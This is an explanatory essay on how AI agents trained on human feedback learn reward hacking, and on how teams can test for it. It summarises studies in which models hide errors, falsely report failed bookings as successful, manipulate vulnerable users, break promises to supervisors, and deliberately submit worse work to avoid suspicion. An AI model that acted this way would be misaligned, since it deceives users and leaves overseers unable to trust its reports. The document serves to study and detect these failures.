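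A suspicious manager creates the opposite problem. If the data are complete but p is 0.3, a good report appears to be worth only 0.4. The agent could add a long log of every check it made. Reading the log takes time, so the true return falls to 0.7, but the manager can now see that nothing is missing and values the report at 0.7. Training therefore favours adding the log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the agent sacrifices real performance to stop people from underestimating it.

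They prove that at least one of these problems must occur if what the person sees is fully determined by what happened, and the policy that looks best isn't truly best, nor the truly best policy the one that looks best. On average,

G_obs − G = overestimation − underestimation

The policy that looks best has a higher G_obs and a lower G than the truly best policy, so its G_obs − G is larger. It therefore has more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

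Lang and colleagues also tested this in simple simulations of an agent installing software, where the person saw only a log. Depending on how suspicious the person was, the agent learned to hide errors or produce unnecessarily detailed logs. Its behaviour changed at levels of suspicion close to those the theory predicted.

Giving the learning algorithm information about what the manager can see and believes helped in some cases. Ordinary training led to the wrong action in all four test settings, while training with this information led to the right one in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those to luck. Even with this information, if two outcomes always look identical to the manager, the algorithm can learn only their average value from feedback, weighted by how likely the manager thinks each outcome is.

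### Agents that learn to manipulate users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports similar behaviour in language models trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In one task, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. The user could not see the tool's output and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned the error. After a few rounds of training, the model often claimed the booking had succeeded or encouraged the user not to travel.

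In another task, users asked for support with harmful habits, and only some of them rewarded the model for encouraging those habits. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour would barely change an average over all users. In the sales example, an agent could learn to keep incomplete rows for managers who check and delete them for managers who don't.

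Two attempts to prevent this had limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

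These experiments used simulated users, and Williams and colleagues designed the tasks to reward manipulation. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so shortening the optimization horizon, as MONA does, would not have been enough without a better source of approval. Training over up to ten exchanges was too unstable to show whether longer horizons make manipulation worse. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

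Evidence from deployed products is mixed. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that training a video recommender directly on user behaviour raised time spent in the app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% for training with a reward model. The report argues that direct feedback reduces reward hacking because it reflects users' real preferences. But the tests measured viewing and time in the app, so they could not show whether the system had increased engagement in ways that users would regret.

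*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers commercial chat models, reaches the opposite conclusion. Its developers found that models trained to predict a thumbs-up were too easy to exploit as a direct reward, and now use them only as an additional score when ranking candidate answers. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. They also usually rated the final answer but not the clarifying questions that led to it, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. A sales agent trained on such ratings could learn to hand over a finished table without asking what to do about the incomplete rows.

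## Testing a trained agent for an unintended objective

Suppose a team has trained the sales agent on several thousand corrections, and complaints have fallen. The agent may have learned to prepare better reports, or only to prepare reports that managers don't complain about. Four checks can help distinguish these two outcomes. The first three are proposals with invented numbers, though earlier experiments resemble parts of them. Researchers have run versions of the fourth.

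### Plant a fault and see where the blame goes

The team starts with sound runs in a copy of the company's systems. At a chosen step they replace the agent's action with a faulty one, such as opening last year's exchange rates, and let the agent carry on from there. Someone who sees only the finished report then writes a complaint, as the manager would. The team gives the log and the complaint to the credit method and calculates

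misplaced blame = negative credit on sound steps / negative credit on all steps

If the team plants the two familiar faults in a 40-step run, simple methods do badly:

| Method | Blame on step 6 (wrong file) | Blame on step 22 (deleted rows) | Misplaced blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit | 2.5% | 2.5% | 95% |
| Discount of 0.95 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 96.7% |
| Exact advantage | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The exact advantage misplaces no blame but misses the unnoticed deletion, so the team should report visible and invisible faults separately.

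The team should also plant faults at different steps. If every fault is at step 6, a method that always blames step 6 will pass. Letting the agent continue by itself after each fault helps avoid accidental clues, such as the missing reasoning that revealed inserted errors in one failure-attribution benchmark. Sometimes the agent will notice a planted fault and repair it, so the team should keep only the runs in which restoring the right action improves the report. The team should also give a mistaken complaint about a few sound runs to measure how much blame the method assigns when no step is at fault. With 100 planted faults, a measured success rate of 50% is accurate to within about 10 percentage points.

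A good score covers only the kinds of fault the team thought to plant. It also doesn't show what goal the agent will learn from correctly placed blame.

### Shuffle the corrections and train again

The team next trains two copies of the agent from the same starting point and on the same runs. One copy gets each credit at the step the method chose. The other gets the same credits, but at random steps within each run. If the second copy does as well as the first, the method's choice of steps did not improve training.

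A third copy with equal credit makes the comparison fairer. In a run of T steps, each credit is equally likely to land on any of them, so

average shuffled credit at any step = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T) / T

Shuffled credit is the same as equal credit on average, but any single shuffle adds noise, so an agent trained on it may do worse for that reason alone. A method that beats shuffled credit but not equal credit isn't worth the extra effort.

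Two experiments described earlier come close to this test. One shuffled GACA's improbability measure among steps, and the other attached simulated customers' reactions to the neighbouring stretch of work. Both changes made the agent perform worse, but neither experiment used corrections from real people.

Measuring small differences requires several repeats. If success has a standard deviation of 3 points across otherwise identical training runs, three repeats of each version leave a standard error of about 2.5 points on the difference, so a 4-point gap could easily be chance. The team could also move corrections between runs to test whether they matter. Some language models get better at mathematics even when they train on random rewards, so improvement alone is weak evidence that the corrections taught the agent anything.

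The test also depends on how the team measures success. If they count complaints, a method that accurately reinforces the steps that hide faults will easily beat the shuffled version, so they need a measure that doesn't come from the managers.

### Compare the complaints with an audit

Suppose managers corrected 20 of every 100 runs before training and 8 afterwards. The team picks 100 runs of each version at random, and auditors compare every report with the original data and the full log. They find 20 faulty runs both times. If every complaint was justified, then

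corrections = faulty runs × share that managers catch

Before training, 20 = 20 × 100%. Afterwards, 8 = 20 × 40%. The agent has become harder to catch and no more accurate, but a team that looked only at corrections would conclude that faults had fallen by 60%. The same fall in corrections can have quite different explanations:

| Faulty runs per 100, before and after | Share caught, before and after | What changed |
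|---|---|---|
| 20 → 8 | 100% → 100% | The agent makes fewer mistakes |
| 20 → 20 | 100% → 40% | Managers miss more of them |
| 20 → 30 | 100% → 27% | The agent makes more mistakes, and managers miss most of them |

The second row doesn't require a plan to deceive. Training on complaints might cut wrong exchange rates from 20 to 8 while unnoticed deletions rise from 0 to 12, so auditors should count each type of fault separately. Deliberate concealment does happen, though. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model gained unauthorised access to the right answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

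The managers may also have changed, since people who have seen many good reports may stop checking them carefully. To find out, the team can mix unlabelled reports from the old and new versions and give them to the same managers in the same week. If the managers catch all of the old version's faults but only 40% of the new version's, the agent has changed. If they catch only 40% of the faults in both, the managers are checking less carefully than before.

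A sample of 100 runs is rather small for this. If auditors find 20 faults, the true rate could plausibly be from 12 to 28 per 100. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 20 to 8 per 100, the team would need to audit about 130 runs of each version. Experts took about 27 minutes per log on the Who&When benchmark, and at that speed auditing each version would take nearly 60 hours.

The team must keep the auditors' findings out of the reward. If passing an audit earns reward, training also teaches the agent to satisfy the auditors, and the team needs a new audit to check the results of the old one.

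Auditors can miss faults too. A team can test them on a model whose hidden objective the team already knows, such as the one that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released. That model learned in training to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal this. It replicates a model that four human teams had investigated in an earlier exercise. Even good auditors learn only what the agent did on the tasks they sampled, and they can't tell from a sound report why the agent kept the rows.

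### Change something the agent should ignore

An agent that has learned the wrong goal can still pass an audit if that goal has so far led to the same actions as the right one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

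Better credit assignment would not have prevented the agent from learning the wrong goal. During training, the moves that brought it closer to the coin also brought it closer to the end of the level, so even an exact advantage for every step would have reinforced "go right" as much as "go to the coin". *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) stresses that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specify the reward correctly.

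The sales agent could make the same mistake if this year's exchange rates have always been the first file in the folder. Even if the trainer correctly traces every correction to step 6, the corrections would then reinforce "open the first file" as much as "open this year's file". The team can reorder the folder to find out which rule the agent learned, much as the MONA researchers swapped the nationality of loan applicants.

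To test whether the agent is trying to avoid complaints, the team should vary what the agent is told about how its work will be checked. They could run the same task with a note that the reader looks only at totals, then with a note that the reader compares row counts. If the agent deletes incomplete rows in 30 of 100 runs with the first note and 5 of 100 with the second, it is preserving the data mainly when it expects the reader to notice deletions.

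Finding no difference would be less informative, because the agent may recognise the note as a test. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* (2026) compares two versions of an open model that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version said roughly twice as often that it might be in a test, and this awareness makes models look safer than they are. The method also detects dependence only on the feature that the team thought to change.

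### Change what the agent believes about its grader

Training a model on invented documents that treat a claim as true can change its beliefs without a note in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took this technique from earlier research and built a test for reward-seeking on it. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that is trying to do what the developers want. Their test separates the two as follows:

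1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, about a fictional world. In one set, the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the opposite. A second set swaps the preferences.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe what the grader and the users want, but never how an AI model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
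3. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses the style.

The result is

gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference over the opposing one. The researchers convert each rate p to log-odds, log[p / (1 − p)], before subtracting, so that they can compare common styles with rare ones. The documents must include the opposing preference because, in early trials where they described only one party's wishes, models assumed that other parties wanted the same. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a style and concluded that the leadership must support it.

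The test covered four checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The styles were neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Comparisons that left out the grader changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to everyone. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

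Højmark and colleagues then replaced the coding styles with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but can't complete its coding task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| What the documents described | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
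| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap in percentage points | 16 | 78 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.75 | 4.2 |

Before it had seen any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often as it did in the first row. The rate fell sharply, to 9%, when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so the model could keep a promise but did so mostly when it held that belief. In a second test, the model could complete its task only by falsifying regulatory reports, and the gap was again small early in training and large later.

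The researchers tested the method on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat on programming tests by editing the test files. For one coding style, the average gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points for the version that cheated. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The method worked less well on a version of gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained to please users. That model still sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

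The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, so they provide little evidence about a task like a 40-step sales report. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because the documents may have failed to change its behaviour for other reasons. We don't yet know how common the shift towards the grader is.

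A team could adapt the test for the sales agent. In one set of documents, the reviewers whose scores train the agent would prefer tables without gaps, and the managers who use the reports would want every row kept. The other set would swap these preferences. An agent that deletes rows only when the reviewers prefer tables without gaps is working for its score. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motives that training could favour, so a test based on reviewers' preferences may miss others. For example, an agent that wants to avoid complaints after deployment might not care what its reviewers prefer.

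### What corrections from many tasks have in common

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, examines why training makes some behaviours more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures in training that raise or lower the rate of a trait, such as deleting incomplete rows.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies similar pressures with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

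change in the trait's rate = Cov(w, s)

Here s is 1 if a run has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. Training multiplies the probability of that run by w, which averages 1 across runs. Suppose half of all runs delete rows before training. If those runs get a factor of 1.1 because they draw fewer complaints, and the others get 0.9, the rate of deletion rises from 50% to 55%.

Traits that have no effect on reward can become more common as well. If 80% of the runs that delete rows also have blue headings, compared with 20% of the others, blue headings rise from 50% to 53%. *Trait Hitchhiking* reports that traits that merely correlated with reward became more common in a small model trained with GRPO. Accurate step credit can remove much of the reinforcement of blue headings, because adding them has an advantage of zero, but deletion is still reinforced because it really does prevent complaints.

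*Physics of RL* hypothesises, based on a simplified mathematical model, that more varied training may favour strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. In the model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start. For example, suppose a developer has 10,000 runs to use. If they are all on a single task, every run can reinforce a lesson specific to that task. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 tasks, only ten runs can reinforce each task-specific lesson, while all 10,000 can still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere.

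This matters to a company that pools corrections from many users. "Check the year of the exchange rates" helps with a few tasks, whereas "leave nothing for the reader to complain about" helps with nearly all of them. A good habit such as "read the instructions carefully" also helps with nearly all of them. A reader of *Physics of RL* similarly pointed out that arithmetic transfers well between tasks and isn't reward-seeking. Pooling therefore strengthens good general habits along with bad ones, and its effect depends largely on how often hiding a fault earns as much reward as avoiding it. A company could measure the effect by training one copy on corrections from 10 tasks and another on corrections from 1,000, with the same total number of runs, and then giving both the test of beliefs about reviewers.

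### When a rewarded hack affects other behaviour

Research from Anthropic suggests that an agent that learns to delete rows may have other faults too. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic used to train its real products. The model learned to cheat. It also began to pretend to share its developers' goals, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, though its training had not rewarded any of these. Safety training on ordinary chat requests made it behave well in chats, but the bad behaviour persisted in agent tasks.

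The study deliberately taught the model about the cheats, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in normal development. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* partially reproduces the results with open models, including a 7-billion-parameter Olmo. The most extreme misbehavior came from models that learned about the cheats from their prompts, but some models that learned about them from synthetic documents misbehaved more often overall.

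One partial remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model in the training prompt that the cheat is allowed. Cheating then no longer conflicts with the instructions, so training is less likely to teach the model to disobey them. Like relabeling, this changes the request to fit what the agent did. Højmark and colleagues note that inoculation prompting can still lead to undesirable behaviour in other situations.

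If an audit finds that training has rewarded deletions, the team should test the agent on more than spreadsheets. Chat questions could easily miss the damage, so the tests need to include long tasks with tools, including some in which the agent could falsify a log or get around a restriction without the user noticing.
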